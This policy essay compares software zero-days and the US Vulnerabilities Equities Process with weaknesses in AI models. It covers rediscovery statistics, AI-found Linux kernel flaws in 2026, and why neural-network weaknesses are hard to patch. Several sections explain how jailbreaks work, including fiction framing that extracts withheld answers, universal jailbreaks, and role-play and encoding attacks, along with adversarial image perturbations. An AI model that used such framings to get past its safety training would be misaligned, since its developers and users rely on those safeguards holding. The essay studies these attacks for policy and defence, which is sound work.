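# Can AI model weaknesses be patched, and how soon do others find them? A comparison with software zero-days

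## What a software equities review assumes, and the AI weaknesses it might be applied to

Intelligence agencies and police forces look for security flaws in software, and sometimes they find one that the software's maker does not know about. Such a flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The agency can tell the maker, who can then repair the product for everyone who uses it, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to get into the computers of a foreign government or a criminal gang, which leaves everyone else who runs the product exposed. Several governments have a set procedure for making this choice, called an equities review, in which officials weigh the interests, or "equities", of different parts of the state against each other. The United States calls its version the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

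AI models have weaknesses too. Users have talked chatbots into answering requests that the developers trained them to refuse, and researchers have made image recognisers mistake one animal for another by changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to see. Governments now test such models, so a government may learn of a weakness that the developer has missed. Whether it should treat that weakness like a software zero-day depends on how similar the two are in whether the developer can repair them and how soon somebody else would find them.

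### Two flaws in Linux

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a case that illustrates the basic terms of software security. In late April 2026, a team called Xint Code published a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. The team had found the flaw, which it named Copy Fail, with an AI scan that took one hour. A flaw is a mistake in the code, and this one had been in nearly every Linux distribution (a packaged version of the system) since 2017. An exploit uses the flaw to break into a machine, in this case with a 732-byte script that gives an attacker full control. The flaw was a zero-day as long as the kernel's maintainers didn't know about it. A patch is the corrected code that the maintainers write and the distributions send out, and it protects only the machines whose owners install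 it. Within days of the publication, Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail to hijack servers.

A second kernel flaw, Dirty Frag, came out a week later. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, tried to prevent the same outcome through coordinated disclosure, in which a finder tells the maker in private, allows time for a patch, and publishes only afterwards. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, popularized a 90-day limit. Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions, but it held for only a few hours. Other people had independently found the same class of flaw and published it, and no distribution had a patch ready when the details spread. Microsoft's security team confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

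Dirty Frag went badly because Kim and the distributions did not have enough time. The embargo made sense only because everyone involved expected it to end with a patch.

### Who decides, and on what grounds

The United States Government (2017) published rules for the VEP in a charter dated 15 November 2017. They apply when the government learns of a newly discovered vulnerability that is not publicly known. The charter favours disclosure, so an agency that wants to withhold a flaw has to show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

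An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own secret networks. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with a stake say whether they agree with the finder's recommendation. If they can't reach agreement, the case goes to an Equities Review Board with members from ten departments and agencies. These include the Department of Defense and the CIA, but also the departments of Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, which have little use for exploits and a lot to lose from insecure software. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and a member that objects to the result can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year. It also has options between secrecy and full disclosure, such as sharing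 advice that protects users without revealing the flaw.

An annex to the charter lists the questions that members should weigh. One is how likely hostile parties are to find the flaw or acquire knowledge of it. "Acquire" covers theft and purchase as well as research.

Several more questions concern mitigation. Can users configure the product so that the flaw does no harm, or does some other mechanism already limit the damage? If the government tells the vendor, how likely is the vendor or someone else to release a patch that works? How many users will install the patch, how soon, and what share of systems will still lack it after a year? The annex also raises the possibility that adversaries will work out the flaw from the patch and attack those who have not yet updated. Building an attack from a patch used to take skilled people days. Himanshu Anand, the security analyst whose cases The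 Decoder reports, used a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes from the published code changes in a set of patches for React, a common web framework.

Reviewers weigh these against how useful the flaw would be to spies and investigators, and against the commercial and diplomatic damage if the government's knowledge of it came out.

### The two assumptions

This way of deciding assumes that a disclosed flaw gets fixed. A White House statement of November 2017 described disclosure as telling the vendor "with expectation that they will patch the vulnerability". The charter is more careful and has reviewers consider how likely a patch is, but most of its mitigation questions would be pointless if a patch were usually impossible. Software repairs tend to fail late in the process, when a vendor is slow to issue a patch or an owner never installs it. Luta Security, a consultancy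 that advises on disclosure programmes, criticises government schemes in particular on this point, saying that identifying a flaw does not fix it and that many organisations lack the internal process to act on a report.

The other assumption is that the case for disclosure gets stronger as it becomes more likely that someone else will find the flaw. If nobody else ever would, the agency could keep it secret without harming other users, as long as the secret didn't leak. If a rival service will find it next month, the agency gets only one month of exclusive use, and after that the rival can use the flaw against the country's own hospitals and banks. Few people dispute this reasoning, but people disagree about how likely rediscovery is. Published estimates differ widely, and AI tools may be raising the chance. When Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop in April 2026, the vendor told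 him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks.

Both assumptions also depend on a flaw having an identifiable location, which is so ordinary in software that the charter leaves it unstated. A maintainer can find the lines that need changing, and two people who each find a flaw can check whether it is in the same lines.

### Weaknesses in a neural network

Programmers write the Linux kernel line by line, but they write only part of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers. Its developers write a fairly short program that computes an output *f*(*x*; *θ*) from an input *x* and a very large set of numbers *θ*, called the parameters. A training procedure then sets the parameters automatically. It starts from more or less random values, runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the parameters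 to reduce the error. In a large language model, training on text sets many billions of parameters this way, and further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests.

This kind of training controls what the network does on the examples and, in practice, on similar inputs, but it guarantees nothing about inputs that are unlike them. A robustness failure occurs when a model that works on ordinary inputs fails on unusual or hostile ones, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, an image recogniser trained on thousands of photographs of cows in green fields may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because in training it could use the grass as a clue just as well as the animal.

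An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, researchers took a photograph of a panda and shifted the colour of each pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice, in a pattern calculated from the model's parameters. People still see a panda, but the model labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

With language models, the usual concern is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Imagine a homework tutor for schoolchildren, trained by its developer to give hints but never the answer. A pupil asks it to write a story in which a character solves the pupil's worksheet aloud, and the story includes the answers. The model already had the answers, and the pupil got round the training meant to withhold them by typing ordinary sentences into the box where every user types.

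That trick may work for one worksheet and fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests. In the tutor's case, it would be a single piece of framing that a pupil could put in front of any question, in algebra, French or chemistry, to get the answer. A universal jailbreak can do more harm because someone who has one doesn't need to find a new trick for each request.

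Weaknesses in a model are different from ordinary bugs in the software around it. A chatbot service also includes login pages, databases of past conversations, the code that loads the model's parameters into memory, and the cloud systems that divide processors among customers. If an error in the database code shows one user another user's conversations, that is a software flaw, and an engineer can find and patch it. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* examines flaws in the cloud systems that run AI and judges the present arrangements for finding, reporting and repairing them inadequate. It criticizes fragmented, voluntary institutions and a lack of transparency. These are serious problems, but they concern how people handle flaws that can be repaired.

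A single component can have both software bugs and robustness failures. Many developers run a safeguard classifier alongside the main model, a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. If the surrounding code never passes uploaded files to the classifier, that is a bug, and the developer can patch it the same afternoon. It is a robustness failure if the classifier receives the file and misclassifies it.

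### Whether the VEP or the 2026 clearinghouse covers models

The VEP charter is older than today's chatbots and does not mention AI models. Its stated scope, vulnerabilities "in information systems and technologies", is broad enough to include a jailbreak. But the charter excludes some things from review, including the misuse of a product's available features to make it behave in non-standard ways. A jailbreak that consists only of typed text could plausibly fall under that exclusion, so officials could argue either way.

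In September 2026, Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, and Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, still treated the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) as the operative American procedure. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the VEP has to change because AI is about to find a flood of vulnerabilities.

The same holds for the newest American institution in this area. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, together with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities to avoid duplicate work, checks the findings, and sets priorities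 for repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) announced its launch in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts doubted the larger promises but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first.

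Gold Eagle feeds the existing system of coordinated disclosure rather than replacing it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces that system to a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, at first by email and since 2020 through a web platform called VINCE. CISA launched its own successor platform in September 2026. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the platform serves vulnerabilities "which may receive a CVE ID", an entry in the standard public catalogue of security flaws.

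All of these arrangements handle flaws in software, and the order's wording is consistent about this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the clearinghouse more loosely, as a place for information on "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", which a reader could take to include jailbreaks. Section 2(d) of the order names only software vulnerabilities. It does not explicitly exclude weaknesses in models, but it assigns nobody to collect them.

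Section 3 of the order does cover models, specifically their capabilities in cyber operations. It calls for classified tests of those capabilities and for a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a review may reveal vulnerabilities and routes to abuse earlier. Government testers could therefore find a jailbreak that the developer does not know about. The order provides for sharing assessments of cyber capabilities with developers "as appropriate", but it does not require anyone to report a jailbreak and does not mention the VEP.

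## How often software flaws are found twice, and how fast they are fixed

Researchers can check both assumptions for software because vendors record who reported a flaw and when the patch came out. Rediscovery is harder to measure than repair, since a spy or criminal who finds a flaw and keeps it secret doesn't appear in any records. Those are the finders who matter most in an equities review. Every published estimate therefore counts something more visible instead, and the estimates differ largely because researchers chose different things to count.

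### Bugs that two people reported

The oldest of these estimates came from a dispute. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that a typical product contains so many flaws that two people will rarely find the same one. If he was right, well-meaning people who publish the flaws they find are mostly telling attackers about flaws the attackers would never have found themselves.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to estimate how often people independently find the same flaw. The bulletins often credit the person who reported a flaw, and occasionally credit two or three. Ozment read the finders' own reports and wrote to some of them to establish that they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited somebody, 14 (7.7%) had at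 least two independent finders. He thought the true share was higher, because Microsoft may not have credited every duplicate and because the count stops on the day of the patch, after which people have little reason to report the flaw. He suggested that people find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools, and partly because when somebody publishes a new type of flaw, others look for it in the same popular products.

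*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the same kind of evidence on a much larger scale. It drew 2,679 flaws from the records of four products: the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relies on. The developers had rated all of these flaws high or critical, except for some medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL. A flaw counted as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it, one of which could be the vendor's own staff or testing software.

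| Product | Years | Flaws | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in that library, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

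People still quote a higher number from this study, 15 to 20% a year. It comes from the version that Herr and colleagues published in July 2017 and replaced that October. They had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug tracker, but Google's automated testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same bug twice. When they checked the Chrome records by hand and filtered the Firefox ones again, the rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points. They also dropped a calculation suggesting that up to a third of the zero-days seen in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping secret.

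### A private stock of exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation research institute, uses data that a group of exploit developers provided on its own stock. Outsiders almost never see such data. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use its products, so its stock is a reasonable stand-in for what an intelligence agency might hold. The data covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and leaves out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to include.

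Ablon and Bogart traced what happened to each flaw. Outsiders had made 75 of them public, usually together with a patch, and 66 were still secret and still worked. In 21 cases, programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons and unknowingly removed the flaw, leaving it only in old versions. Another 13 flaws were in products that the vendor had stopped maintaining, so they will never be patched. BUSBY had published eight itself, and the status of 24 was uncertain.

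They then considered an owner of such a stock who removes the dead exploits at regular intervals. If the owner did this every year, outsiders would have discovered and disclosed a median of 5.76% of the stock since the previous removal, though individual years varied a lot. If the owner did it every 90 days, the figure would fall to 0.87%. If the owner never removed any, about 40% of the stock would be dead after the full 14 years.

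They also estimated how long an exploit lasts, from the day BUSBY finds the flaw to the day somebody else makes it public. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The estimated average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter of exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

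An agency would like to know in advance which group a flaw belongs to. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, and found no significant differences. Few flaws in each category had become public, so the comparison could have missed a real difference, but the data give officials no simple rule for choosing which flaws to keep.

### Why the numbers differ

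Part of the explanation is that the two 2017 studies looked at different flaws. BUSBY wanted flaws that it could turn into reliable exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that people in that business differ from those who report bugs to vendors in both what they look for and how they look for it. Fuzzing, which feeds a program junk input until it crashes, often finds different flaws from those an expert finds by reading the code. There is a small hint of this difference in BUSBY's own stock, where seven of the nine exploits bought from outsiders died, after less than a year and a half on average.

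Herr and colleagues counted all reported serious flaws, including shallow ones that many people could find. Less serious flaws seem to be rediscovered even more often. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, told them that 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported through its programmes were rediscoveries, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

The studies also covered different time windows. Herr and colleagues could see a second report only if it arrived before the patch, so they tracked each flaw for weeks or months, while Ablon and Bogart could track one for years. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that occurred within a year came in the first month. Herr and colleagues describe their figures as annual rates, but the count levels off after a few months, when the patch is out and people stop reporting. It is safer to read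 12.7% as the share of serious flaws that a second party reports before the vendor has fixed them. The data provide no evidence that another 12.7% would be reported in the second year if the vendor did nothing.

The studies also define a match differently. Ablon and Bogart counted one only when a particular group held the flaw and someone outside that group published it. Herr and colleagues counted one whenever any two finders reported the same flaw, so their rate depends on how many people are searching and how well the vendor pays them. They concede that some of these finders were not fully independent, because researchers follow each other's work and search where a colleague has just found something.

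Neither study measures the chance that a hostile party finds the flaw, which is the question in the VEP charter. Ablon and Bogart could not get data on an adversary's stock of flaws, so they used public disclosures instead, and they call the assumption behind this weak. The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA hacking tools provided one glimpse of a real government stock. Someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in that leak, and the vendor had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on this 20% figure because nobody outside the NSA knows what part of its stock the leak represents.

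### From one year to five

An agency that keeps a flaw usually wants it for longer than a year. If the chance *r* that somebody else finds it is the same every year, the chance that nobody else finds it in *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*, and the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Yearly rate | Origin of the rate | Found within 5 years | Found within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Private exploits, yearly clear-out | 25% | 44% |
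| 12.7% | Reported bugs, October 2017 version | 49% | 74% |
| 17.5% | Reported bugs, middle of the July 2017 range | 62% | 85% |

At the lowest rediscovery rate, an agency that holds a flaw for five years will probably still be the only one that knows about it, but at the highest rate it probably won't be. A difference that looks modest over one year can therefore change the decision about whether to keep the flaw secret.

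The rate is not constant in either study. The early bunching among the reported bugs already shows this. The RAND figures do not fit a constant rate of 5.7% a year, which would compound to 25% after five years, because half of the exploits in the survival analysis were dead after 5.07 years. At constant risk, an average life of 6.9 years implies a rate of about 13.5% a year, more than twice the 5.7%.

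Two choices by Ablon and Bogart probably explain much of the gap. They took the median across years, which gives little weight to the worst years, and they kept in the stock exploits that had disappeared in a code rewrite or whose status was unclear. The survival analysis excluded those exploits. For an official who wants to know whether a flaw will stay secret as long as the code is in use, the survival figures seem the better guide. By those figures, the odds are about even after five years.

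### What maintainers saw in 2026

All of these figures are from before AI models could find serious flaws by reading code. Willy Tarreau, a long-time maintainer of the Linux kernel, described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. Two years earlier, the kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week during 2025, and the increase was worthless AI-generated reports. Since the beginning of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau added that the team now saw duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before, with two people finding the same bug using possibly slightly different tools.

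By May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, was calling the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and, because the list is private, could not see each other's reports. Torvalds reasoned that bugs found this way are "pretty much by definition not secret". Under the project's new documentation, people should treat any flaw they find with AI as already public and send it straight to the maintainers of the affected code.

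Other maintainers had been arguing about this since April on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything an AI-assisted researcher reported, and to stop handling such reports under embargo. Lang (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, supported him from experience at the software company Red Hat, where independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues before the embargo ended. In the same thread, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs were reported more than once.

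ROI AI (2026), writing in the thread from a company's sales address, disagreed and said it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had reported about a dozen bugs to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. The company has an interest in the value of AI-found bugs, but its experience is also compatible with the others'. If 12.7% of flaws had a second finder, twelve bugs in a row without a duplicate would still happen about one time in five. This would be very unlikely at Samba's rate, but ROI AI was reporting to a different project, and a maintainer may not tell the first reporter when someone else reports the same bug.

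These are impressions, including Bagnall's estimate of a third. They carry weight because they come from people who read the reports every day, and several projects describe the same thing. But nobody in the thread published a count, and their impressions are hard to compare with the older studies. Tarreau gives only rough tallies of incoming reports and doesn't say how many are duplicates. One duplicate a day among five to ten reports would be 10 to 20%, which is roughly what Herr and colleagues estimated for Chrome and Android in 2017. Some reporters were also sending in bugs whose fixes the kernel team had merged weeks earlier, and these are not rediscoveries of a secret flaw. The thread does seem to be good evidence that duplicates have become common on a list where they used to be almost unknown, and that they now arrive quickly.

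### Six bugs and three models

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic presented its model Claude Mythos Preview, along with accounts of flaws it had found in widely used software. A small study, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), tested whether publicly available models could find six of these flaws with public patches, in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and the video software FFmpeg. For two or three of the six, the link to Mythos is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

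David and Gervais made the task easier than real bug hunting by giving each model the file that contained the flaw, but not the patch, the security notice or any hint about the cause. Each of three models had three attempts at each bug. An attempt counted as a hit only if the model identified the right location, the cause, how an attacker would trigger the flaw and what would happen as a result. They judged this by hand.

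GPT-5.5 found the target bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, finding the FreeBSD bug all three times and one of the FFmpeg bugs twice. While working on that FFmpeg bug, it also found another of the six bugs in the same file, so it found three of the six in all. Kimi K2 found none. The third model, which David and Gervais call Claude Opus 4.7, found the FreeBSD bug once. However, the identifier they list for it carries a date in May 2025 and appears to belong to an older model, so its score may not reflect what newer Claude models can do.

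The differences between the bugs are more informative than the overall hit rate, which means little with only 54 attempts on six bugs. In the FreeBSD case, the program copies data of a length the attacker chooses into a 128-byte space, a mistake visible within a few lines. The models found it in four of nine attempts. None found the Linux bug, although its file was by far the shortest, because the damage happens in code far from the mistake. The models usually settled early on some other suspicious passage in the file and reported that.

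Jacob Bachmeyer had argued on the mailing list that any language model will give a similar result to the next person who asks a similar question, so AI-found flaws should count as public knowledge. That looks about right for the FreeBSD bug. GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost about 61 dollars, or 12 dollars per hit, and anyone can repeat them, though outside the experiment they would first have to pick the right file. But the same model with the same instructions missed three of the bugs every time and found a fourth only by accident. An average such as "a third" may therefore combine some flaws that many people will find within weeks with others that almost nobody will find. That fits the wide range of lifetimes in BUSBY's stock, and it makes an average a poor guide to any single flaw. However, David and Gervais gave each attempt a small budget, and they point out that Anthropic's own search used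 many more workers and repeated attempts.

### From report to repair

Vendors fix most of the serious flaws they hear about in products they still maintain. For the 14 Microsoft flaws with two or more finders, Ozment recorded between 43 and 758 days from the first report to the patch, and half took longer than about 110 days. Those cases are old and probably slower than average, since a long wait gives a second finder more time to find the same flaw. Ozment put the usual time at under three months. Open-source projects can be much faster. Someone close to OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that the wait there could be as short as seven days, and the five days planned for Dirty Frag were in the same range.

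Herr and colleagues note that users and organisations often put off installing a patch for months or longer, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers long after the vendor has released the fix. The delay depends a lot on the kind of software. Bagnall describes colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, which runs data centres, but whose workstations update small programs automatically. Some products never get a patch, such as those with the 13 flaws in BUSBY's stock that no vendor will repair.

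Language models now help attackers work back from a patch to the flaw. Himanshu Anand went from patch to exploit in 30 minutes, while BUSBY's developers, who were among the most skilled in the industry, needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit. These times are not directly comparable, because BUSBY's exploits had to work reliably for customers, often on several versions of a product. Still, an owner who waits a week to install a patch takes a bigger risk than before.

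This is also why Bagnall hesitates to give up coordination, even though he sees so many duplicates. If attackers can quickly build an exploit from a patch, it matters more that all distributors release the fix at the same time, which they can arrange only by talking beforehand. Under the kernel's new rule, maintainers instead handle AI-found bugs in public. This saves them the time spent protecting a secret that may not exist, but it lets anyone watching see the fix before the distributions have shipped it.

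The volume of reports can also slow fixes. The kernel list receives five to ten reports a day, more than ten times as many as two years earlier, and somebody has to check each one and write and test a fix if the bug is real. The team has brought in more maintainers, and Torvalds asks people to send a patch with their report. His colleague Greg Kroah-Hartman does this with a bug-finding system that he runs on a desktop computer. The daily figures count incoming reports, not unfinished repairs, so the size of the backlog is uncertain. But a government that disclosed a large stock of flaws to the kernel team all at once would add to a workload that the team already struggles to handle.

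None of this makes the flaws hard to repair. Once a machine has the corrected software, nobody can exploit the flaw there, however many people know about it.

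## Why a neural network's weakness has no faulty line to correct

Copy Fail was one mistake in one piece of code, so a single patch would stop every script attackers could write to exploit it. Weaknesses in a neural network don't have such clear boundaries, so it is hard to say whether a developer has repaired one without first deciding what counts as a single weakness.

### What counts as one flaw

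If the homework tutor gives away an answer when a pupil asks for a story, the flaw might be the pupil's exact message. It might instead be the attack family, meaning every attack that uses the same technique in different wordings or forms. Here, the family covers any request that hides a worksheet inside fiction. Or the flaw might be the property of the model that lets fiction work as an attack.

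"Patched" means something different for the message, the family and the property. The developer can patch the message in a minute by blocking that text, but the pupil can get round this by renaming the character. To patch the family, the developer trains the model on many such stories until it refuses new ones too. Success is a percentage on a test set, and somebody has to decide what still counts as a story. Patching the property would mean that no reframing works, in fiction or otherwise. No test could confirm this, because a pupil can always write a message that isn't in the test.

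A patch can block one kind of attack and leave a model vulnerable to others. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried 28 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. The most successful role-play attack on GPT-4 worked for 75% of the requests but never worked on Claude, which refused even a harmless request in the same framing. But for every one of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks got an answer out of Claude. Anthropic could truthfully have told a government that the role-play jailbreak was patched, but the government could not have concluded from this that Claude would refuse those requests.

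In software, a CVE number identifies one flaw. The RAND report *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) calls for criteria for adding AI weaknesses to such catalogues. It sorts the weaknesses of generative AI systems into 31 classes and describes many of them as "only partially patchable", because they arise from the data, the architecture and the goals of training. This assessment is pessimistic partly because each class is closer to a property than to a single attack. Someone who counted individual attack messages instead would find nearly all of them patchable.

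### Many small changes that add up

The simplest case in which a weakness has no location is a linear classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use it to explain why tiny changes to a picture can have large effects. The classifier multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

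Suppose a positive score means the picture shows a handwritten 7 and a negative score means a 3. An attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount *ε*. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds *ε* to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts *ε* from every pixel with a negative one. Each change raises the score by *ε*|*w*ᵢ|, so the total increase across *n* pixels is *εmn*, where *m* is the average absolute weight.

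If *ε* is 0.01 and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, a single pixel can move the score by at most 0.001. The table compares the attacker's changes with random changes of the same size. The random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about *εm*√*n*.

| Number of pixels | Shift in the worst direction | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
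| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

A change in the worst direction would move the score of a 10,000-pixel picture of a 3 from −4 to +6, while random noise would hardly move it. In practice the weights tend to shrink as the number of pixels, *n*, grows, so the shift grows more slowly than in the table, but it is still √*n* times as large as the shift from random noise. Ordinary testing can therefore miss the problem completely.

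Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With *ε* at 0.25, on a scale where 0 is a blank pixel and 1 is full ink, the error rate rose to 99%. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. The changes that caused the panda to be classified as a gibbon were much smaller, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store.

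No single weight in the classifier is wrong. Each one helps to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack gains a little from every one. Halving all the weights would halve the amount by which the attack shifts the score, but it would also halve the scores of unaltered pictures, so the same attack would still succeed.

It is less certain how well this explains deep networks. Designers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and an attack calculated as if the whole network were linear fooled one deep network on 89.4% of test digits. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the response of deep networks bends more often between a picture and its attacked version than along a random direction. This suggests that the networks are not simply linear around each picture. The linear case still shows how a harmful change can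 be made up of many harmless ones, but something else must explain why a deep network is sensitive in those particular directions.

### Clues that work but break easily

One possible source of the weakness is the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that pictures contain patterns that predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function *f*(*x*) of the picture *x*. A feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint texture that people can't see.

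In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so that every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the new network got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were chosen at random. In a harder version, all pictures of one category were given the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible objects would lower its score. It still got 43.7% right. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The new network must have learned what cats look like from the imperceptible changes.

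This makes repair expensive. If a developer stops a network from using the fragile patterns, it also loses information that helps with ordinary pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use fragile features from adversarial bugs, its term for blind spots in one particular set of parameters. The distinction matters for patching because retraining from a new random start might well remove a blind spot, but a new network trained on the same pictures would probably learn the same fragile features again.

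Other papers question what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a developer could hardly remove such a feature without also removing the recognisable one it belongs to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that they are features in the full sense, which would require a network to be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

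A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store information. A layer with *n* numbers can represent more than *n* features if it gives them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, only a few features are active at once, and the network can learn thresholds that suppress these small false signals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can choose an input that makes many of the false signals add up and exceed the threshold. The arithmetic is the same as with the pixels, but it happens inside the network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the overlap as a tradeoff that lets the network hold more features than it has dimensions, so removing it would reduce the number of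 features the network can hold.

Researchers demonstrated this mechanism in toy models in 2022, but nobody has shown how much of a large network's weakness it explains. A network could have both this problem and fragile features.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

A jailbroken chatbot has usually interpreted the request correctly, so jailbreaks need a different explanation from misread pictures. Wei and colleagues propose two causes.

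Wei and colleagues call one reason safety training fails "competing objectives". Developers train a language model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, it may contain harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that make a refusal an unlikely continuation. To check that these instructions caused the harmful answers, Wei and colleagues neutralised them and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for another. They argue that a larger model would have the same conflict, because it comes from what the training rewards. Some training formulas also penalise moving too far from the original model, which had no safety training.

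The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training teaches it to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it can follow some requests in forms it has never practised refusing. GPT-4 could read requests in a certain text encoding and answered about a third of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them, so in this case the weakness came with the added ability. A developer can train a model to refuse requests in one more format, but the next model will be able to read additional formats.

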